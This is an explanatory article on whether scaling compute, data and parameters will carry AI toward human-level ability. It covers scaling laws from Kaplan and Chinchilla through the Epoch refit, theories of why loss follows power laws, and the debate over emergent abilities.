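# Will scaling learned systems keep improving them toward human-level ability?

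## What does the claim about scaling say?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from adjusting internal numbers, called parameters, using data, rather than from rules someone wrote by hand. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are the best-known kind. Learned systems have become far more capable since about 2012, and over the same period developers have trained them with far more computation ("compute"), more data and more parameters. Scaling means increasing these inputs. Some researchers hold that further scaling will bring machines to human-level ability and beyond. Others expect the gains to level off, or think the method lacks something that more compute can't provide.

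### How a language model learns

Nearly every system in this debate is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and training changes the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network. Its early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. No programmer chooses what the layers detect. A large language model has hundreds of billions of parameters, most of which are weights.

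A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and most general phase of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, a manuscript in the philosophy of science, use the phrase "the cat jumped on the". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "table" a probability of 0.20, and the next token is "table". The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "table" more likely. If the model later gives "table" a probability of 0.40, the loss drops to about 0.92. If it had given "table" only 0.01, the loss would have been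 about 4.61.

A model's loss is its average prediction error over many tokens, so lower is better. Developers measure it on text they kept out of training, so that memorising the training text doesn't lower the score. The correct answer for each prediction is the token that comes next in the text, so developers can train on a large part of the internet without anyone labelling it.

A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but much worse at doing what a user asks. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses while it answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) treats it as another way to scale, because developers train "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning to write out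 long chains of intermediate steps, and performance improves with a larger budget for those steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from larger models alone. So someone who says scaling has slowed and someone who says it continues can both be right about the same year, if the first means pretraining and the second means all uses of compute.

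### From the perceptron to AlexNet

The method dates back to at least the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts, most of the field had turned to hand-coded rules instead. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections, for instance, and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Neural networks came back in the 1980s with backpropagation, a way of computing how each weight affects the network's performance, but disappointed again because networks with many layers were very hard to train. Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on neural networks at Toronto, later said that he and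 his colleagues had thought they lacked the right algorithm, but "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale" (quoted in MacKenzie 2026, *AI's Scale*).

The evidence for that verdict came in 2012. By then, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had assembled ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, at a time when "people did not believe in data", as she said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Researchers had also noticed that graphics chips made for video games were fast at the matrix multiplication that neural networks need. Hinton and two of his students used both the pictures and the chips to train a network that became known as AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with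 a new prologue, report that the network had 60 million parameters and trained on about 1.2 million images for five to six days on two graphics chips. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, their entry's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They added that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the result.

### Two hypotheses under one name

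The scaling hypothesis, a generalisation from that experience, is that general learning methods gain cognitive ability as developers scale them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that people use the phrase for two claims, one much stronger than the other.

The weak hypothesis is only that loss on unseen data falls as a power law of training compute, which roughly means that each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. The strong hypothesis is that models unexpectedly gain new cognitive abilities as their loss falls. Its most extreme version is that scaling is enough to reach human-level ability.

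*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) introduces the scaling hypothesis as predictably better performance over an expanding range of tasks, but the formal version it gives is the scaling laws, which are about loss. Connecting lower loss to better performance takes a further claim, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the usual candidate the compression hypothesis. A model cannot memorise text it has never seen, so to predict that text well it must find compact regularities in the text it was trained on. According to the argument, the most compact account of a text is a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-developed AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality behind it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite some support from an experiment on a language model that played the board game Othello. The model had built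 an internal representation of the board, and that representation affected its moves. This result is far from showing that every fall in loss brings a better model of the world.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting, while the strong one matters and, as usually stated, can't be falsified. If loss stops falling as compute grows, the weak hypothesis is false. But if a bigger model lacks some ability, a believer in the strong hypothesis can always expect it at the next size up, because the hypothesis doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. This criticism is fair, though it applies more to the loose wording than to the idea. They ask researchers to name the ability, the test and the amount of compute in advance, which would make the claim falsifiable.

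### Four links, and who doubts them

Spelled out in full, the case for reaching human-level ability by scaling has four steps:

1. Inputs keep growing. Developers go on finding more compute, more data and the money for both.
2. Loss keeps falling as the inputs grow.
3. Lower loss brings ability at tasks people care about.
4. Ability reaches the human level and passes it.

If someone gives each of the four steps a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier steps are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A person can therefore accept most of the case and still think the conclusion is probably false. Sceptics do not all reject the same step.

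Sutskever doubts that the supply of data can keep growing. In a talk that MacKenzie quotes, he argues that compute is increasing but "we have but one internet", and developers have already used it. This is a leading doubt about one link in the claim, though Sutskever is also the source of a leading argument for another. The specialists MacKenzie spoke to did not dismiss the worry, but one thought AI systems might soon produce useful new training data themselves.

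Other sceptics expect the loss curve to flatten, which would refute the weak hypothesis. MacKenzie raises a problem that arises even if every trend holds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires a fixed multiple of the resources used for the previous gain, so resources have to grow exponentially to keep progress steady. Altman also assumes that lower loss translates into greater intelligence, which is disputed too.

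Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt, but do not reject, the claim that lower loss brings ability, because they see a problem with how ability is measured. Commentators have credited GPT-4 and Claude 3 with IQs of 150 and 100, respectively. But a person's results on such tests correlate with one another in a way that the models' results do not, so nobody knows what the number measures for a model. They add that a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers.

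The best-known objection is to the claim that scaling will reach human-level ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). He and researchers like him grant that scaling has worked, but they think people have a way of learning that the models lack. A reporter for Transformer notes that she passed her driving test after 50 supervised hours behind the wheel, while the system in Waymo's self-driving cars still makes strange mistakes after more than 200 million miles. The comparison is a little unfair because she had also spent her childhood seeing and moving about, but that accounts for little of the gap. Transformer also concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and the objection rests instead on a view of what intelligence requires.

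*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that machines are unlikely to stop improving near human level. Owners of a program can copy it along with everything it has learned, run it faster and pool the experience of many copies, and each of these advantages grows with compute. The report makes this claim most confidently for collectives of AI systems. The argument concerns what happens after a machine matches a person, and gives no reason to expect that scaling will produce such a machine.

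The chain also describes only one route to greater ability. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can raise a model's ability without lowering its pretraining loss. A flat loss curve would therefore be strong evidence against the weak hypothesis, but it would leave open whether models can reach human-level ability.

### Scaling alone, or scaling plus ordinary research

Much of the public argument is about the word "just" in LeCun's sentence. The stronger claim is that scaling up today's recipe is enough to reach human-level ability. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) attributes this view to a 2022 paper by DeepMind researchers, who wrote that a broadly capable and adaptable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". The 2026 paper objects that enlarging a single model brings diminishing gains. The weaker claim is that scaling is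 enough when combined with ordinary research, meaning the better training methods, cleaner data and small design changes that laboratories steadily produce anyway.

The record fits the modest claim much better. AlexNet is the standard example of the benefits of scale, but Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks so large using the traditional kind of unit. In one test, a network with the newer units reached the same training error six times faster. They also needed techniques to stop the network from memorising its training images. Progress still depends on more than scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing hardware improves by about 1.5 times a year per dollar, that investment in it grows 2.5 times a year, and that algorithms need about a third of the compute they needed a year earlier for the same result. They multiply these to get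 growth in "effective compute" of about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for some 45% of that growth, so scaling alone would leave out nearly half of the trend. They attribute the algorithmic gains largely to the combined effect of many small changes.

A defender of scaling plus research can therefore agree with every word of LeCun's sentence. The two sides disagree about how much is missing. LeCun wants a substantially different architecture, one that predicts compressed, abstract descriptions of the world instead of individual words or pixels. Sutskever holds that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Reasoning models are hard to classify because training by reinforcement learning to reason at length was a new idea that developers then scaled.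 How people classify these models affects whether they see the gains since 2025 as vindicating scaling or as evidence that scaling needed a new idea to keep working.

### What would count as arrival

"Human-level ability" also has more than one definition. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions of AGI or something close to it. They then propose a scale that grades a system by the percentage of skilled adults it can match on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills but excluding physical tasks. "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean the "Competent" level.

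OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that waits for instructions does not meet this definition, however capable it is, and neither does one that only matches human performance. Morris and colleagues place the definition at their "Exceptional" level. OpenAI now puts less emphasis on the term, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

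In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to economic value. They divide this into ten equally weighted domains taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed. A system must score 100% to qualify. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that could not store such memories but was perfect in the other nine domains would fall short at 90%, though it might be able to do a great deal of paid work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

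Researchers have reached very different verdicts on GPT-4, released in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that it and its rivals already were AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt almost any task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliable performance does not qualify, and rated the leading chatbots "Emerging", the lowest level on their scale. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it rejects human ability as the standard and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. By that standard, a model that had mastered every existing test through extensive training would still need to be tested on how quickly it learns new tasks.

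## How predictably does prediction error fall with scale?

Researchers have measured the fall in loss as developers add parameters, data and compute far more closely than the other three steps in the case for scaling. The measurements follow a power law, as the weak hypothesis predicts. Loss is proportional to x^−α, where x is the amount of some input. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line, and the exponent α is its steepness. For language models α is small, so loss falls slowly as the input grows.

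### Learning curves in four fields

Theorists had expected error to fall as a steep power law of the amount of training data. Most of their results gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so four times the data would at least halve the error. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu tested this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained versions of leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on progressively larger subsets of each model's training set. Each subset was about twice the size of the one before, and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For every subset, the team searched for the model size that did best on data kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-chip time.

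In all four fields, error fell as a power law of the amount of training data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent was about 0.31 for image classifiers' rate of wrong first guesses, 0.13 for translation, and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. Doubling the data therefore cut an image classifier's error rate by about 19% and a whole-word language model's loss by about 4%.

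Better designs hardly changed these slopes. Two kinds of network with quite different architectures had almost the same exponent when predicting words. A change of training algorithm lowered the error curve for character-level models by about 5% but left it about as steep as before. Because the curve is so shallow, achieving the same 5% reduction by adding data would take about 1.7 times as much data, which helps explain how small algorithmic improvements can add up to a large share of progress.

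The straight line also covers only part of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected error to level off on very large datasets, because wrong labels and real ambiguity make some error unavoidable, but they saw this only on toy problems. Between these extremes, some models drifted off the line. The word models began to do so at about a tenth of their full dataset. The team attributed this to poor tuning, probably correctly, and adjusting the training settings usually closed much of the gap. But this explanation makes the law harder to refute, because a researcher can blame any departure from it on tuning.

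### Straight lines over eight orders of magnitude

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) points out that the Baidu team had shown that a power law exists without giving a way to predict the error of a particular model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied formulas for language. They worked mainly at OpenAI and used transformers, the network design behind today's large language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted a separate law for each input, assuming that a shortage of the other inputs was not holding the model back:

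- L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training set
- L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050, where C is compute and the developer picks the best model size for the budget

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c only set the height of each line, and they depend on details such as the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The loss followed these lines over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in parameters. The network's proportions had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrow layers and a similar number of parameters.

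The compute exponent, 0.05, shows how fast returns diminish. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a million. The curve alone doesn't show whether anyone can or should pay for that much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten before loss reaches zero. Zero loss would require a model to predict every token correctly and with complete certainty, which is impossible because text such as "the cat jumped on the" can continue in more than one way. But they saw no flattening even at the largest scales they tested, so they could not estimate the level at which loss would stop falling.

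### The floor under the loss

Two years later a DeepMind team added a floor to the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

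E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of human writing would have, because several words could reasonably come next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, since a network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor, even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since the model is trained on only D tokens, with a limited number of parameter updates. These last two terms shrink separately, so a bigger model does not reduce the loss from too little data.

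Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives:

- A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083
- B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163
- L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the penalties shrink to about 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this step takes a hundred times as much compute to lower the loss by 6%. The probability the model assigns to the actual next token (the geometric mean over many tokens) rises from about 14.4% to 16.3%. The ideal predictor would assign about 18.5%.

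The same step looks much better when measured from the floor. The reducible part of the loss fell from 0.247 to 0.124, or about 50%. The "million times the compute" figure comes from a formula without a floor, in which enough compute can halve any loss. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94, because 0.97 is below the floor, but a hundredfold increase can halve the reducible part. Neither percentage measures how much more useful the model has become.

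*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* observes that the two formulas behave similarly within a certain range and very differently beyond it. At the compute in the example, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a loss of about 1.71. At a hundred times that compute, it gives 1.36, far below DeepMind's floor. The two teams used different text and vocabularies, so the loss levels are not strictly comparable, but the shapes of the curves are, and only DeepMind's levels off.

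Nobody has observed the floor directly. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted losses between 2 and 5, so their estimate of 1.69 is an extrapolation below everything they measured. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives the floor as the uncertainty that remains about the output once the model has its input. Supplying more relevant input, such as a document from a database, can therefore lower the floor without changing the model, but the uncertainty that comes from taste or opinion remains.

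### Dividing compute between parameters and data

For a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the training tokens. Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, treats this tradeoff as central to the subject. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most new compute should go into bigger models. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

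Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), which seems at odds with their advice to favor larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The separate exponents for data and parameters don't capture this effect.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they found which of their training runs had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and located the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve of loss against model size. Third, they derived the split from the fitted formula. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, compared with Kaplan and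 colleagues' 0.73.

DeepMind then tested the prediction. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team's analysis predicted that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large and varied test collection. Gopher's compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so this was a real test of extrapolation. The team cautions that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which might have included some of the test material, and that they had only two comparable runs at that size.

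The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI ran their experiments. During training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a model does best if this reduction finishes when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so they measured short runs partway through a long schedule, when the loss was higher than it would have been on a schedule matched to the run. This would hurt large models on small compute budgets most, since they train on the fewest tokens. The best model size for a small budget would then appear smaller than it is, and the best size would appear to grow too fast as budgets rise. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind also found that the trend curves slightly, so small models give different projections from large ones. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models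 had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million.

The teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave them cleaner curves. The omission is minor for large models, but one of their two-layer models had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table. A model of about 1.5 billion parameters is some 3,700 times larger than that one by their count, but only about 230 times larger with the table included. Leaving out the table also makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does, though the arithmetic doesn't show how much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 this explains.

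Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb, but it minimizes only the compute used for training. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects many users has reason to choose one and train it on more tokens than the rule suggests.

### What the replication corrected

The formula had a flaw that the Chinchilla test didn't expose. The constants in DeepMind's paper gave a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Epoch AI, investigated the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and the loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 usable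 runs out of more than 400, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and they refitted the same formula to those runs.

The original optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that they met the program's criterion for stopping. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required some 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from the fitted value of 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

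The table works the earlier example with both sets of constants.

| | Published fit (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Corrected fit (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
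| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The correction strengthened DeepMind's advice, because all three methods now agree on roughly equal growth. But the floor remains uncertain. The two estimates of E differ by 0.12, which is as much as the loss falls with a hundredfold increase in compute in the published version of the example. Formulas that predict nearly the same loss for a trained model can still give very different estimates of how much improvement remains.

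### Why a power law at all?

There is no agreed explanation, but the main candidates make different predictions about where the line should bend.

One explanation begins with the geometry of the data. Texts or images may vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw form allows, so that they lie on a surface, or manifold, with d dimensions. A model could divide this surface into N patches and give one answer for each. Halving their width takes twice as many patches on a line, four times as many on a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. Error shrinks as the patches do, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d and is small when the data vary in many independent ways. This fits the Baidu finding that the slope depends on the task and hardly at all on the network. The line should bend once the patches are finer than any real structure in the data, or if the developer switches to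 data with a different number of dimensions.

Another explanation treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills or facts, some needed constantly and most rarely. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), and that models learn the common ones first. After a model has learned n skills, the remaining error comes from the skills further down the list and is proportional to n^−α. With α at 0.34, learning ten times as many skills leaves about 46% of the removable error. Average error falls smoothly even if the model picks up each skill suddenly. If the list is finite, loss should drop faster than the power law as the model nears the end of it. If the pattern of frequencies changes partway down the list, the slope should change there.

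The third candidate explanation is based on the statistics of language. A reader who has seen a whole page can guess the next word better than one who has seen three words, but each extra stretch of text helps less. Distant words are also more weakly related, so a model needs more data to learn how they are related. If both effects follow power laws, the loss will too. As Majumdar notes, Cagnetta and colleagues have derived the exponent for data from theory. On this view, the line should bend where the long-range patterns run out, or where they span more text than a model can read at once.

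The skills account and the language account both derive a power law by assuming that skills or correlations already follow one. Neither explains why they should, although researchers can check whether they do. The language account is the easiest of the three to refute, because researchers can measure correlations in a text before they train anything on it.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* instead explains the fall in loss by the network's internal structure. A language model has to represent many more features than it has room for, so the features overlap and interfere. The loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width. Another part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, because the layers mostly average out one another's errors. The number of parameters, N, grows with depth times the square of width. If a developer increases width and depth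 in proportion, each grows as the cube root of N, and the model penalty should shrink as N^−0.33, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 in the table. If a developer made networks wider but never deeper, the curve should bend, because the part of the loss that depends on depth would stop falling.

Majumdar's own theory counts only the larger of the two penalties, because he argues that the scarcer resource, parameters or data, sets the loss. He treats DeepMind's sum as a special case for models with a good balance of the two. The formulas give different predictions when someone increases only one of them. In the worked example, the data penalty is larger, at 0.163, and using ten times the parameters with the same data would lower the loss by about 0.045 under DeepMind's formula but by almost nothing under Majumdar's. His derivation also assumes a power law in the structure of the tasks, so the objection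 to assuming one applies here too.

Researchers have had the most trouble explaining the floor, the level at which error stops falling with scale. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes the power-law part as rigorously understood but the levelling-off as unexplained. Majumdar offers an account of the floor, but it is too recent to have been tested much.

### Bends, and fits that go wrong

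A broken power law follows one exponent for a stretch, then bends and follows another. Hestness and colleagues sketched a simple case, a learning curve that starts flat, falls, and then flattens again. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a gentler bend. They fitted separate lines to the small, medium and large models along their best-loss frontier and got different slopes, which suggests that for very large budgets the best model may be smaller than their formula implies. They left this curvature out of their main analysis. Adding bends to a formula makes it fit past data better, but no formula can recover a bend that lies beyond the largest model, because the data contain no sign of it.

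Even a formula without bends is hard to fit. DeepMind's has five unknown constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to start an optimiser from every point on a grid of possible values (4,500 in the original version) and keep the result with the smallest error. The error measure gives less weight to unusual runs so that a few failures don't distort the curve. Very different constants can still fit almost equally well. In the corrected Chinchilla fit, for example, the constant B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The curve is much more certain than the constants that define it, which matters only when someone uses those constants to project far ahead or to support a theory.

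A formula can fit a set of training runs closely and still predict much less accurately far outside their range. *Skaling* (2026) compares DeepMind's formula with one in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' version. On two sets of training runs, DeepMind's formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in loss. However, its errors far outside the range of the fit were about three times as large as inside it on one set and six times on the other. The alternative did far better when the researchers fitted both formulas to a limited selection of runs from the first set. With all of those runs available, it was barely better at long range.

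Other researchers often can't check such choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) examines studies that reached conflicting conclusions and shows that the equation, the training setup and the optimiser can each affect the result. Of the 51 papers it covers, 45 state a numerical scaling law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve and 19 provide the analysis code. Besiroglu and colleagues found the Chinchilla error only because the original graph happened to preserve the data.

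### How far a fitted law can be trusted

A scaling law is most reliable within the range of models used to fit it. If a developer has trained models of 1 billion and 10 billion parameters in the same way on the same text, the loss of a 4-billion-parameter model should be close to what the law predicts.

Predicting the loss of a larger model is riskier but often works, as long as the training recipe stays fixed, including the text, vocabulary, network design and learning-rate schedule. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) notes that most research fits scaling laws within a single family of models. Developers need such predictions because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. Chinchilla shows that the method can pick a better design at many times the compute used in most of the experiments, but it doesn't show that the same formula will hold over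 another millionfold increase in compute. Keeping the recipe fixed is also difficult. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that what a model learns depends on how well numerical signals pass through the network and how well the optimiser works, as well as on size. If a larger model misses the forecast, the cause may be a limit of scaling or an engineering fault, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

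Constants fitted under one training recipe may not hold under another. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, models that look up documents and models that combine text with images often depart from the usual patterns, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025). Some results do carry over. Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly the same split between parameters and data for web text and for computer code. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues more broadly that the laws transfer well because "compute" in them stands for an abstract amount of work, whatever hardware or software carries it out. That is a good reason to expect another power law after a change of method, but a developer still has to measure its slope and floor. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' runs all used less than one full pass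 through the training data, so their constants may not hold for a developer who has run out of new text and must train on the same text again.

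## Do new abilities follow from lower error, and can they be foreseen?

A developer who knows that a model's loss will fall to 1.9 still doesn't know whether the model will be able to add two four-digit numbers. Loss is an average over every token in a varied body of text, and any one ability affects only a few of those tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. If a model goes from guessing these digits (a loss of about 2.3) to getting nearly all of them right (0.01), its average loss falls by about 0.00002. That is too small to see on a loss curve, and a tiny improvement in spelling could produce the same fall.

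A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its loss on that answer to that question, which can differ from its average loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*: some documents are harder to predict than others, and a test question may resemble nothing in the training text.

### Abilities that only larger models have

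In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities they call emergent, meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As training compute increases, scores on these tasks stay near random guessing and then rise well above it, so someone who had seen only the scores of the smaller models would have predicted more failure.

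Most of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which researchers put a few solved examples before the question without changing the model's parameters. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero. The score jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure compute. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored far higher.

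Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached around 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and improved one with 68 billion. But other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training can lower it.

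Wei and colleagues' most instructive case is Word in Context, a test in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network design or training objective was responsible, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. That explanation was reasonable but wrong, since Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute. This doesn't mean that scale will fix every failure. Wei and colleagues also list dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

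### Smooth progress on an all-or-nothing test

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^10. The table uses invented numbers, but the loss on each step, −ln p, follows an ordinary power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute.

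| Compute (smallest model = 1) | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right, p | Chance of getting all ten right, p^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

A researcher who counts correct steps sees steady progress from the start, while one who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees almost nothing at first and then a steep climb. A test with too few questions can also miss a weak ability. On 100 questions, the smallest model would get 0.03 right on average, so the researcher would almost certainly record a zero and conclude that the model lacked the ability.

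Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for exact answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

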